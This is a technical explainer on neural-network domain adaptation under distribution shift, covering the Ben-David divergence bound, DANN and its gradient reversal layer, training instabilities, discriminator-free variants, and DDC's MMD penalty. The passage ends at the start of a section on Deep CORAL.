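# Domain-adversarial and domain-separation methods for adapting neural networks to distribution shift: how they work and how well they hold up

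## What problem do these methods solve, and why might matching features help?

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with mismatches between the data a model is trained on and the data it has to work on. A neural network that accurately classifies new examples from its training distribution often becomes less accurate when the camera, the hospital or the writing style changes. Labelling examples from the new setting would usually restore the accuracy, but it is slow and expensive, while unlabelled examples are often nearly free. The methods described here date from 2014 to 2016, and researchers still build on their central idea, which is to use those unlabelled examples to train the network so that its internal features have much the same distribution in both settings.

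### The setting and its baselines

Suppose a developer wants a network that reads house numbers in street photographs, but has no labelled photographs. The developer can generate as many labelled digits as needed from computer fonts. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) generated about 500,000 such images from Windows fonts. They varied the text, position, orientation, stroke and background colours, and blur, choosing the ranges by hand to imitate SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a standard collection of photographed digits. The generated images still differed from the photographs, mostly because real photographs have structured clutter in the background.

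Here the synthetic digits are the source domain and the photographs are the target domain. Formally, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. The learner receives labelled pairs from the source distribution and unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. It has to produce a classifier with low target error, which is the probability of mislabelling a new target input. This setting is called unsupervised domain adaptation, where "unsupervised" refers only to the target data.

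Every result is compared with two baselines. A source-only model learns from the source labels with no adaptation, and a target-only model learns from labelled target data. On the house numbers, Ganin and colleagues measured 86.74% accuracy for the source-only model and 92.20% for the target-only model. *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) describes these baselines as empirical lower and upper bounds, though neither bound is strict. Adaptation can leave a model less accurate than the source-only one, which is called negative transfer. This happened on the same task with subspace alignment, an older method that maps the main directions of variation in one domain onto those in the other, which scored 86.44%. The target-only model is an upper bound only when target labels are plentiful, and an adapted model can beat it when they are few.

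The usual summary of a result is the gap closed, the share of the difference between the baselines that a method recovers:

gap closed = (adapted accuracy − source-only accuracy) / (target-only accuracy − source-only accuracy)

Ganin and colleagues' method, DANN, reached 91.09% on the photographs, closing 4.35 of the 5.46 points between the baselines, or 79.7% of the gap. This percentage needs careful reading because it depends on how far apart the baselines are. In the same paper, DANN raised accuracy by 19 points, from 54.90% to 73.85%, when adapting from photographed digits to the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. That closed only 42.6% of the gap, since the target-only model scored 99.42%. A narrow gap also magnifies small differences. Bousmalis and colleagues reran DANN on the house numbers and got 90.3%, less than a point below the original result, but with their baselines of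 86.7% and 92.4%, this closed 63% of the gap instead of 80%.

### What can change between two domains

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, as P(x) × P(y given x) and as P(y) × P(x given y). The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives the standard definitions of covariate shift and label shift. In the examples below, the only input is whether an image is blurred, and the label is whether it shows a 7.

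Under covariate shift the distribution of inputs changes while the label given an input stays the same.

- Source: 20% of images are blurred; 50% of blurred images and 30% of sharp ones show a 7.
- Target: 60% of images are blurred; still 50% of blurred images and 30% of sharp ones show a 7.

Under label shift the class proportions change while the inputs within each class stay the same.

- Source: 10% of images show a 7; 40% of the 7s and 20% of the other digits are blurred.
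- Target: 30% of images show a 7; still 40% of the 7s and 20% of the others are blurred.

Label shift also changes the probability of each label given an input. The probability that a blurred image is a 7 rises from 0.04 / 0.22, about 18%, in the source to 0.12 / 0.26, about 46%, in the target. A classifier that has learned the source probability is therefore miscalibrated on the target, even though each digit looks the same in both domains.

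Under conditional shift the distribution of inputs within a class changes.

- Source: 10% of images show a 7; 40% of the 7s are blurred.
- Target: 10% of images show a 7; 80% of the 7s are blurred.

(Usage varies. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, a benchmark of adaptation methods, also count a change in the label given the input as conditional shift.)

Real pairs of domains mix these kinds of shift. House numbers on a street start at 1, so photographs of them probably contain a larger share of 1s than images from a generator that draws digits evenly. Clutter in the photographs also changes how every class looks. But the correct label for a given image doesn't depend on its domain, so covariate shift is also a fair description at the pixel level.

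The standard remedy for covariate shift and label shift is to reweight the source examples so that the sample resembles the target. Reweighting cannot do much for the house numbers, because giving a clean synthetic digit more weight doesn't make it look like a cluttered photograph. A representation that keeps the shape of the strokes and drops the background might help. This relies on an assumption that Lalou and colleagues call subspace shift, which is that some function of the input has the same distribution in both domains, and so does the label given that function's value. A deep network could perhaps learn such a function.

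The second half of that assumption does not follow from covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) that a feature extractor can map two images with different labels to the same feature vector. The probability of each label given that vector is then an average over all the images mapped to it, and the mix of images may differ between domains. If synthetic 3s and photographed 8s share a feature vector, that vector corresponds to "3" in one domain and "8" in the other, even though no image's label has changed.

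### A bound on the target error

The theory behind feature matching starts from a way to measure how different two domains are. Let H be a class of classifiers that output 0 or 1, for instance all linear rules on a given set of features. The H-divergence between source S and target T is twice the largest difference in how often a member of H outputs 1:

d_H(S, T) = 2 × max over h in H of |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|

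The divergence, strictly a supremum, runs from 0 to 2. If the rule in H that best separates the two domains outputs 1 on 95% of the photographs and 5% of the synthetic digits, the divergence is 2 × 0.90 = 1.8. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons for considering only rules in H instead of every possible set of inputs. The unrestricted distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it also counts differences that don't affect the errors a classifier in H can make.

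Their bound uses a slightly larger class, written HΔH. Each of its rules outputs 1 exactly where some two classifiers in H disagree. For every classifier h in H,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

where λ is the lowest value of source error(g) + target error(g) that any single classifier g in H achieves. In plain words, the target error is at most the source error, plus a measure of how far apart the domains are, plus the error of the best single classifier for both domains at once. With a source error of 3%, a half-divergence of 0.10 and a λ of 0.02, the target error cannot exceed 15%.

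The proof is short. Take g to be the best joint classifier.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate of disagreement exceeds the rate on source inputs by at most ½ d_HΔH.
3. On the source, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their source errors added together.

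The terms add up to the source error of h, half the divergence, and λ, which is the sum of g's two errors. The 2006 paper stated the result using d_H itself. One step of that proof holds only if H already contains the disagreement rules, so the later version includes them in the divergence. Ganin and colleagues quote the earlier form.

During training, the developer can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the divergence from unlabelled data in both domains. Estimating the third term, λ, requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They left λ out as negligible in their experiments on product reviews. That seems reasonable there because a classifier that rewards positive words and penalises negative ones should work for both books and kitchenware.

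The bound's numerical value is nearly useless. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a correction that grows with the complexity of H and shrinks as the samples grow. For linear rules on 1,600 word features and 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, roughly the size of those experiments, the correction is about 9.7 with 95% confidence, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is still useful for identifying which quantities a training procedure should try to make small.

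### Measuring divergence with a domain classifier

Finding the most revealing rule in H is itself a classification problem. Give every source example the label 0 and every target example the label 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and measure its error e on held-out examples, with the two domains in equal numbers. If it errs equally often on both, it outputs 1 on a share 1 − e of the target and a share e of the source. The difference is 1 − 2e, and doubling it as in the definition gives the proxy A-distance:

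proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

A domain classifier that does no better than chance has an error rate of e = 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error rate of 5% gives 1.8, and a perfect classifier gives 2.

The estimate can be too low because a trained domain classifier may miss the best rule in H. Ben-David and colleagues note that this makes it only a lower bound on the divergence, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound. For example, a weak domain classifier that errs 40% of the time gives a distance of 0.4, but a better classifier on the same features might err 10% of the time and give 1.6. A high proxy distance is therefore good evidence that the domains differ, but a low one is weaker evidence that they match.

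In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues tested how the visible terms relate to accuracy. They trained a part-of-speech tagger, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, using 100 labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and applied it to biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of the words: the roughly three million original features; a random projection of them down to 200 dimensions; and structural correspondence learning, which describes features by how often they occur with "pivot" features common to both domains.

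| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a domain classifier was wrong only about 5% of the time. The random projection made the domains almost as hard to tell apart as structural correspondence learning did, but it also made parts of speech harder to identify, and its target error was more than twice that of the original features. Low divergence helps only when source error is also low. Even with both, the gain over no adaptation was under four points, and this was a single experiment.

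However, features can help classifiers transfer even when they make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding of this on Amazon reviews, using features from denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn by reconstructing corrupted inputs. The domains were easier to tell apart with these features than with raw word counts. This is consistent with the bound, which only limits how high the target error can be, so a model may do well even at high divergence. But it means that the proxy distance alone is a poor way to rank representations.

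### From the bound to the methods

Ordinary training lowers the source error and leaves the divergence wherever it happens to fall. A feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an input into the vector on which the classifier works, can be trained to lower both. If the classifier does well on source features, and target features have the same distribution, then it should do well on the target. That is the inference, and the 2006 paper already suggested an algorithm along these lines. Four methods carry it out in deep networks:

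- DDC, from Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, adds to the classification loss a penalty on the distance between the average source feature and the average target feature at one layer, a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
- DANN, the method most directly derived from the bound, trains a domain classifier on the features and uses a gradient reversal layer to train the feature extractor against it.
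- Deep CORAL, from Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalises the difference between the covariance matrices of source and target features.
- DSN, the domain separation network of Bousmalis and colleagues, splits the features into a part shared by both domains and a part private to each, and aligns and classifies only the shared part.

The inference holds only if λ stays small. The classifiers in H take the features as input, so training can change λ when it changes the features, and no term in the loss measures this change. Assuming covariate shift does not remove the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift and a small divergence together do not guarantee that adaptation will succeed unless some classifier does well on both domains.

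Later theory has described the missing quantity better, but measuring it still requires target labels. A 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues replaced λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this difference has no definite value where one domain contains inputs that never occur in the other. Cluttered photographs and clean synthetic digits seem to be such a case. Their version pairs source points with nearby target points and compares the labels in each pair. It is well defined and can be estimated from samples, but the samples must be labelled in both domains.

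New adversarial methods rely on the same condition. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns features from unlabelled source and target data together, using a domain discriminator to align them, and then trains a classifier on the source labels alone. The guarantee for the target domain assumes that the features have the same distribution in both domains, and that the distribution of labels given those features is also the same. Unlabelled target data is enough to test only the first assumption.

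## How does domain-adversarial training work?

Domain-adversarial training runs a domain classifier, like the one behind the proxy A-distance, alongside the main network and uses its gradients to make the domains harder to tell apart. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the method for deep networks. Ganin and colleagues later combined it with parallel work on networks with one hidden layer and called it DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network.

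### Three networks and one objective

DANN has three parts:

- The feature extractor turns an input into a feature vector.
- The label predictor turns that vector into class probabilities.
- The domain classifier turns the same vector into a probability that the input came from the target domain.

In most of the image experiments, the domain classifier has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a choice Ganin and colleagues admit was arbitrary. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier and keeps the other two parts, which form an ordinary network.

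Let L_y be the label loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct class) over source examples. Let L_d be the domain loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct domain) over source examples plus the same average over target examples. The objective is

E = L_y − λ L_d

where λ sets the weight of the domain loss. (The papers use the same letter for this weight as for the joint error in the bound, but the two are unrelated.) Training looks for a saddle point of E. There, the feature extractor and label predictor minimise E for the given domain classifier, and the domain classifier maximises E for the given features. Since L_d has a minus sign, maximising E over the domain classifier just means making it as accurate as possible. The feature extractor is pulled both ways, towards a low label loss and a high domain loss.

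With learning rate μ, the three updates are:

- feature extractor: θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
- label predictor: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- domain classifier: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

This objective only approximates the divergence in the bound. To cover that divergence, the domain classifier must be able to express every disagreement between two label predictors. Ganin and Lempitsky describe a design that could do this, with two copies of the label predictor side by side, followed by a small network that checks whether their outputs differ. They did not use it in their experiments. In *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) recall an earlier result that if the domain classifier can be any function, DANN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and target features. That divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and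 log 2 when they do not overlap.

### The gradient reversal layer

Standard neural network software minimises a single loss, but in DANN one part of the network must increase a loss that another part decreases. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer outputs its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The developer can then minimise L_y + L_d as usual, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all three updates.

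The plus sign in that sum is necessary. Ganin and colleagues print the combined loss with a minus sign, which, together with the reversal layer, would train the domain classifier to be wrong and the feature extractor to make the domains easier to tell apart. The earlier paper has the right sign, and the update rules in both papers are correct.

We can work through one update by hand. The feature extractor has a single weight w and computes the feature f = w × x from an input x. The label predictor gives class 1 the probability σ(v × f), and the domain classifier gives the target domain the probability σ(u × f − 1.5), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The weights w, v and u start at 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and λ is 1. The batch contains one source input, x = 1 with class label 1, and one target input, x = 2.

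1. The features are 1 and 2. The label predictor gives the source example's correct class a probability of 0.731. The domain classifier gives the target domain a probability of 0.378 for the source example and 0.622 for the target example, so it leans the right way on both.
2. For a log loss, the gradient at the score inside σ is the predicted probability minus the true label. For the class label this is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Multiplying by v and x gives ∂L_y/∂w = −0.269, and multiplying by f gives the same value for v.
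3. For the domain labels, the differences are 0.378 on the source example and −0.378 on the target example. So ∂L_d/∂w = 0.378 × 1 − 0.378 × 2 = −0.378, and the gradient for u is the same.
4. The reversal layer changes the sign of the domain gradient for w only. The total gradient for w is −0.269 + 0.378 = 0.109.
5. The new values are w = 0.989, v = 1.027 and u = 1.038.

Increasing w would have lowered both losses, so without gradient reversal w would have risen to 1.065. With the reversal, w falls, and the gap between the two features shrinks from 1 to 0.989. Meanwhile, the larger u makes the domain classifier more sensitive to the remaining gap.

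The label gradient and the reversed domain gradient point in opposite directions here, so λ determines which one prevails. If λ were below about 0.71, w would still rise. *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection* (2026) describes the same conflict in networks that process video and sound, where it can slow convergence. The conflict may be stronger for video than for sound, so applying the same correction to both works poorly.

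### Batches and schedule

Ganin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images, half from each domain. The label loss uses only the source half, and the domain loss uses the whole batch. Because the halves are equal, a domain classifier that ignores the features can do no better than chance.

They raised λ gradually according to

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, about 0.46 at a tenth of training, 0.76 at a fifth and 0.99 at half. An untrained domain classifier produces gradients that are mostly noise, and the schedule keeps them away from the feature extractor until they carry some information. In the worked example, λ would pass 0.71 about 18% of the way through training, and only then would w begin to fall.

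The schedule for λ applies only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trains at full strength from the first step, so that it learns as fast as the label predictor. During training, the learning rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.0017. Ganin and colleagues chose the learning-rate schedule for good convergence and low source error, but they did not tune the λ schedule. The λ schedule has nevertheless become a default. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) uses its formula unchanged, including the constant 10.

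### What the original experiments found

In the simplest test, the source data were points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class. The target data had the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. DANN classified every point in both domains correctly, while a plain network of the same size misclassified some target points. Each network's 15 hidden units correspond to straight lines across the plane. Many of the plain network's lines separated the classes but also roughly tracked the rotation, which made them useful for telling the domains apart. Adversarial training largely eliminated such lines.

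On real text the benefit was much smaller. Ganin and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which give twelve source-target pairs. Each network learned from 2,000 labelled source reviews, and DANN also had 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. They chose the settings by reverse validation, which needs no target labels. DANN beat the plain network on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. It gained 2.2 points from DVDs to electronics, but the other eight gains were half a point or less, and the average over all twelve pairs was 0.2 points. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method, though the improvement may be too small to matter.

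DANN's gains were larger on features from denoising autoencoders, which help classifiers transfer but also make the domains easier to separate. On these features, DANN beat the plain network by about one point on average, though it again did worse in two comparisons. It also greatly reduced the features' proxy A-distance.

DANN is known mostly for its results on images. One test used MNIST-M, which places MNIST digits over patches of colour photographs and inverts the photograph's pixels wherever the digit has ink. People find MNIST-M only slightly harder to read than MNIST, but a network trained on digits with plain backgrounds does badly on it. Another test adapted a network from 100,000 synthetic traffic signs to photographs of real ones, in 43 classes. Both papers ran the same four tasks, and the table gives the source-only accuracy followed by DANN's.

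| Source and target | Earlier paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.5% → 81.5% (+24.0) | 52.3% → 76.7% (+24.4) |
| Synthetic to photographed house numbers | 86.7% → 90.5% (+3.8) | 86.7% → 91.1% (+4.4) |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2% → 71.1% (+11.9) | 54.9% → 73.9% (+19.0) |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 74.0% → 88.7% (+14.7) | 79.0% → 88.7% (+9.7) |

All eight comparisons favour DANN, but the sizes of the gains changed between the two papers. The gain when adapting from SVHN to MNIST grew by seven points and the gain on traffic signs shrank by five, largely because the source-only baselines changed. A later method that beats DANN by two or three points on one of these tasks may therefore not be better.

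The Office dataset contains 31 kinds of object in Amazon product pictures, digital SLR photographs and webcam images. It is too small to train a deep network from scratch, so Ganin and colleagues started from AlexNet, which was already trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when adapting from Amazon to webcam images. Between the two cameras, the source-only model already reached 96% or more, and DANN added 0.3 points in one direction and 1.4 in the other.

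DANN clearly failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, although it did well in the reverse direction. The source-only model classified about 25% of the SVHN digits correctly, and DANN did not improve on it. Ganin and colleagues point to the difference in variety between the datasets. A network trained on SVHN has seen many fonts, colours and backgrounds, and its features for the two domains already overlap a good deal before adaptation, whereas a network trained on MNIST has seen only white strokes on black, and its features for the two domains lie far apart. They write that this "probably explains" why adaptation worked in only one direction, but they did not test the explanation.

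### When the domain classifier is too accurate

The domain gradient nearly vanishes when the domain classifier is very confident, which would make distant domains hard to align. In the worked example, raising u makes the classifier more confident if the features stay at 1 and 2 and the threshold stays halfway between them. The domain gradient on w is −0.38 at u = 1 and −0.55 at u = 3, but only −0.07 at u = 10 and below 0.001 in magnitude at u = 20. By then the classifier gets both examples right with near certainty, so its loss is almost zero and a small change in the features barely changes the loss. The label gradient, at −0.27, is then hundreds of times larger than the domain gradient.

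Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, identified this vanishing gradient as a weakness of DANN. Raising λ does not solve it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. When the two sets of features do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 however far apart they are, so its gradient is zero for any λ. A weaker domain classifier would pass back a stronger gradient, but it would also measure the difference between the domains less accurately. The domain classifier's size and learning speed therefore matter a great deal, and the theory does not say how to set them.

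Ganin and Lempitsky had already tried one way around the problem. The developer swaps the domain labels when updating the feature extractor, instead of reversing the gradient, so the extractor learns to make the domain classifier output "target" for source images and "source" for target images. A confident domain classifier then has a large loss on the swapped labels and passes back a large gradient. They saw no significant improvement in their experiments.

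Shen and colleagues replaced the domain classifier with a critic, a network that outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The critic is trained to maximize its average output on source features minus its average output on target features, while its output may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between features. The largest achievable difference is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that features would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the only source feature is at 1, this distance is 1 when the only target feature is at 2 and 99 when it is at 100. In both cases, moving the features one unit closer lowers the distance by one, so the gradient does not vanish when they are far apart.

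The drawback is the condition on the critic's slope, which Shen and colleagues enforce only approximately. They apply a penalty at the features and at random points between them, and train the critic for several steps before each update of the feature extractor. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in image generators, where the usual alternative is to add noise until the two distributions overlap. More noise gives better gradients, but the model then learns the noisy distribution instead of the real one.

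Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler change: softening the domain labels, so that the domain classifier learns to output, say, 0.9 for a target example instead of 1. This is equivalent to comparing two mixtures of the domains, each containing a little of the other. On rotated MNIST digits, it raised average accuracy from 52.1% to 62.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to better gradients, but softening doesn't help if the domains are fully separate and the classifier outputs exactly 0.1 and 0.9. Those outputs match the softened labels, so the gradient it passes back is zero. The gains probably come from limiting the classifier's confidence before that point, and from tolerating domain labels that mean little because some images could belong to either domain.

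### When training circles instead of settling

Even when the gradient is large enough to learn from, the updates may not reach the saddle point. A simple model of the game has two numbers, the gap g between target and source features and the weight u that the domain classifier puts on it. At each step, u rises by 0.1 × g, because a larger weight helps the classifier more when the gap is wider, and g falls by 0.1 × u. If g starts at 1 and u at 0, the gap closes after about 16 steps. By then u is large, so g keeps falling past zero and the target features end up on the other side of the source features. The domain classifier then has to reverse its weight, and the cycle continues. Each step also moves the pair slightly further from the solution (g = 0, u = 0), so after 100 steps it is 64% further away than when it started.

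Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed the full game between the three networks. They define a solution as a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no network can lower its own loss by slightly changing its weights. Near such a point, the curvature of the losses pulls the weights inward, the competition rotates them, and the finite size of each step pushes them outward. Gradient descent settles only if the learning rate is small enough for the inward pull to exceed the outward push, and stronger rotation requires a smaller learning rate. In their example, the rotation is about 33 times as strong as the pull, and their formula requires a learning rate below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what the formula gives.) The analysis assumes that training starts near an equilibrium, which nobody can check for a real network.

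Their remedy is a more accurate step, the second-order Runge–Kutta method. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then makes the real step using the average of the old and new gradients. In the two-number model, this cuts the outward drift over 100 steps from 64% to about 0.1%. On VisDA-2017, which tests adaptation from rendered 3D models to photographs, DANN's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8% with the new method, but the learning rate and batch size also changed, so the new step may not account for the whole gain. Each step takes up to twice as long.

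The choice of optimiser also affects stability and target accuracy. Acuna and colleagues found that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the learning rate for each weight, was the least stable option on digits. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) found that Adam ends at points where the label loss curves sharply, while plain stochastic gradient descent finds flatter points and gets better target accuracy. To find flatter points, they then computed each gradient at the nearby weights where the loss is highest.

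The effect of flattening depended on which loss was flattened. One test, on a task from art to clip art, used a variant of DANN whose domain classifier also receives the class predictions. The baseline scored 54.3%. Flattening the label loss raised this to 55.7%, while flattening the domain loss lowered it to 51.0%. Flattening the domain loss made the domain classifier less accurate, so it gave a poorer estimate of how far apart the domains were. For DANN itself, flattening the label loss added about one point on average over four tasks with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 3.3 points with a vision transformer.

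Recent theory has not settled when DANN converges. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simplified version and found no guarantee of convergence if the domain classifier and feature extractor update at the same time, as they do with the reversal layer. Alternating updates did converge in their analysis, given a small enough learning rate and a start near the solution. *FAST-CAD* (2025), which applies DANN to stroke diagnosis, offers a proof that training converges when the two networks have different learning rates that shrink over time. Its assumptions include a limit on the size of the gradients, which does not by itself prevent circling, since the two-number model can circle with small gradients too.

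### Training without a separate domain classifier

Another response is to remove the domain classifier and use the label predictor in its place. Chen and colleagues proposed this for images in 2022 as the discriminator-free adversarial learning network (DALN). *Domain Adaptation for Multi-label Image Classification* (2025) extends the idea to images that show several kinds of object. Kaloga and Kodrasi tested it on speech and compared it with DANN in *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification* (2026).

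DALN puts the class probabilities for a batch into a matrix, one row per example, and computes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when the predictions are both confident and varied. With two examples and two classes:

- Confident and varied predictions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a norm of 2.
- Confident but identical predictions, (1, 0) and (1, 0), have a norm of 1.41.
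- Undecided predictions, (0.5, 0.5) twice, have a norm of 1.

A network trained on source labels tends to make confident, varied predictions on source data and less confident, less varied ones on target data. The domain loss is the norm of the source predictions minus the norm of the target predictions, divided by the batch size. The label predictor learns to increase this difference and the feature extractor learns to reduce it, with a gradient reversal layer between them. Training is still adversarial, but it has to balance only two networks instead of three.

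Kaloga and Kodrasi trained a small network on top of a large pretrained speech model with fixed weights. The main task was to recognise the speaker's emotion. They measured the share of each emotion's examples that the model recognised, averaged across emotions, and compared it with the source-only model's. CDAN, in the third column, is the variant of DANN that uses class predictions.

| Shift | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
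|---|---|---|---|
| Between English datasets (6 pairs) | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Between languages (12 pairs) | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Added background noise (7 datasets) | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |

DANN beat the source-only model on only two of the twelve language pairs, and it lost 25.6 points from French to German. DALN beat the source-only model on eight. In a separate test on detecting Parkinson's disease in noisy speech recordings, DANN gained 10.2 points and DALN gained 14.6.

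These results are a fair warning for developers who must use DANN without target labels. Kaloga and Kodrasi chose every setting on source data alone, including the steepness of DANN's schedule for λ, and source accuracy is a poor guide to how strong the adaptation should be. Some of DANN's poor results may therefore come from poor settings. The comparison also doesn't show that the separate domain classifier was at fault, because DALN also changes what the network learns by directly rewarding confident and varied predictions on the target data, which DANN does not do.

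## How do DDC and Deep CORAL match feature statistics without an adversary?

Many of DANN's difficulties come from training networks against each other. DDC and Deep CORAL instead measure the difference between the domains with a fixed formula, which compares the features' means in DDC and their covariances in Deep CORAL. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the whole network.

### DDC and the distance between means

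AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, known as fc6, fc7 and fc8. The first two of these have 4,096 units each, and fc8 has one unit per class. Tzeng and colleagues inserted a layer of 256 units between fc7 and fc8, on the reasoning that a narrow layer leaves less room for details peculiar to the source images. Their loss is

L = L_C + λ × MMD²

where L_C is the classification loss on labelled images and λ again sets the weight of the domain term. The MMD is the length of the difference between two mean vectors at the new layer:

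MMD = ‖mean source feature − mean target feature‖

Images from both domains pass through the same weights, and each training step computes the two means from the current batch.

Tzeng and colleagues set λ to 0.25, which keeps the emphasis on classification. A much smaller value gives the penalty no effect, and a much larger one pulls all the feature vectors so close together that the classes are hard to separate. On one split of the Amazon-to-webcam image task, the network without the penalty learned faster at first but then overfitted to the source, and the penalised network ended with higher target accuracy.

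They also used the MMD to decide where to put the new layer and how wide to make it, which requires no target labels. Of the pretrained network's three fully connected layers, fc7 had the lowest MMD, so they put the new layer after it. They then trained networks with new layers from 64 to 4,096 units wide, doubling the width each time, and kept the one with the lowest MMD, which had 256 units. That width did not give the best test accuracy, but it avoided the extremes, where accuracy suffered.

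This is weak evidence for the MMD as a selection rule. The MMD ranked the three layers correctly on one split, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. The MMD also depends on the scale of the features. If one layer's outputs are half as large as another's but otherwise identical, its MMD is also half as large, even though the domains are no better matched.

### What a kernel adds

Two distributions can have the same mean and still look quite different. The general form of the MMD deals with this by comparing examples through a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two feature vectors are:

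MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k across the domains

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the version for finite samples, which leaves out each example's comparison with itself. If k is the dot product, called the linear kernel, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the means. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ), which is near 1 for nearby points and near 0 for distant ones. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical when the kernel is Gaussian, which is not true of a linear kernel.

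Suppose a feature is always 0 in the source domain and is −1 or 1, equally often, in the target domain. Both means are 0, so DDC's penalty is 0. But with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, the average similarity is 1 within the source, 0.509 within the target and 0.368 across the domains, so MMD² is 0.77.

MMD² depends strongly on the kernel width γ. At γ = 100, all these points count as near neighbours, and MMD² falls to 0.0003. At γ = 0.01, it rises to 1.5, but points from different domains are then so dissimilar under the kernel that moving them slightly barely changes MMD². The gradient therefore vanishes, much as it does with an overconfident domain classifier.

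In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) extended DDC to many kernels and several layers. Their network, DAN, also starts from a pretrained AlexNet. It keeps the first three convolutional layers fixed, fine-tunes the next two, and adds an MMD penalty at each of fc6, fc7 and fc8. They chose these layers because earlier work had found that features in higher layers are more specific to their original task. Matching only one of these layers would leave the others mismatched.

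At each layer, DAN mixes 33 Gaussian kernels whose widths run from 1/256 to 256 times a typical distance between examples. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Choose the mixing weights that make the MMD as large as possible relative to the noise in its estimate, so that the penalty reflects the clearest difference between the domains.
2. Update the network to reduce the classification loss and the MMD with those weights.

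DAN therefore has a kind of adversary, and Long and colleagues call its objective a minimax problem. But this adversary controls only a few dozen mixing weights, and a standard quadratic program finds their optimal values directly.

Comparing every pair of examples takes time that grows with the square of the batch size. DAN instead divides the batch into groups of two source and two target examples and makes four comparisons in each. With 64 examples per domain, that means 128 comparisons instead of about 8,100, though the estimate is noisier. DDC's published formula uses a linear kernel, so computing the mean of each domain's features is enough. Long and colleagues describe DDC's running time as quadratic, which is true for a general kernel but not for this one.

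### Deep CORAL and the distance between covariances

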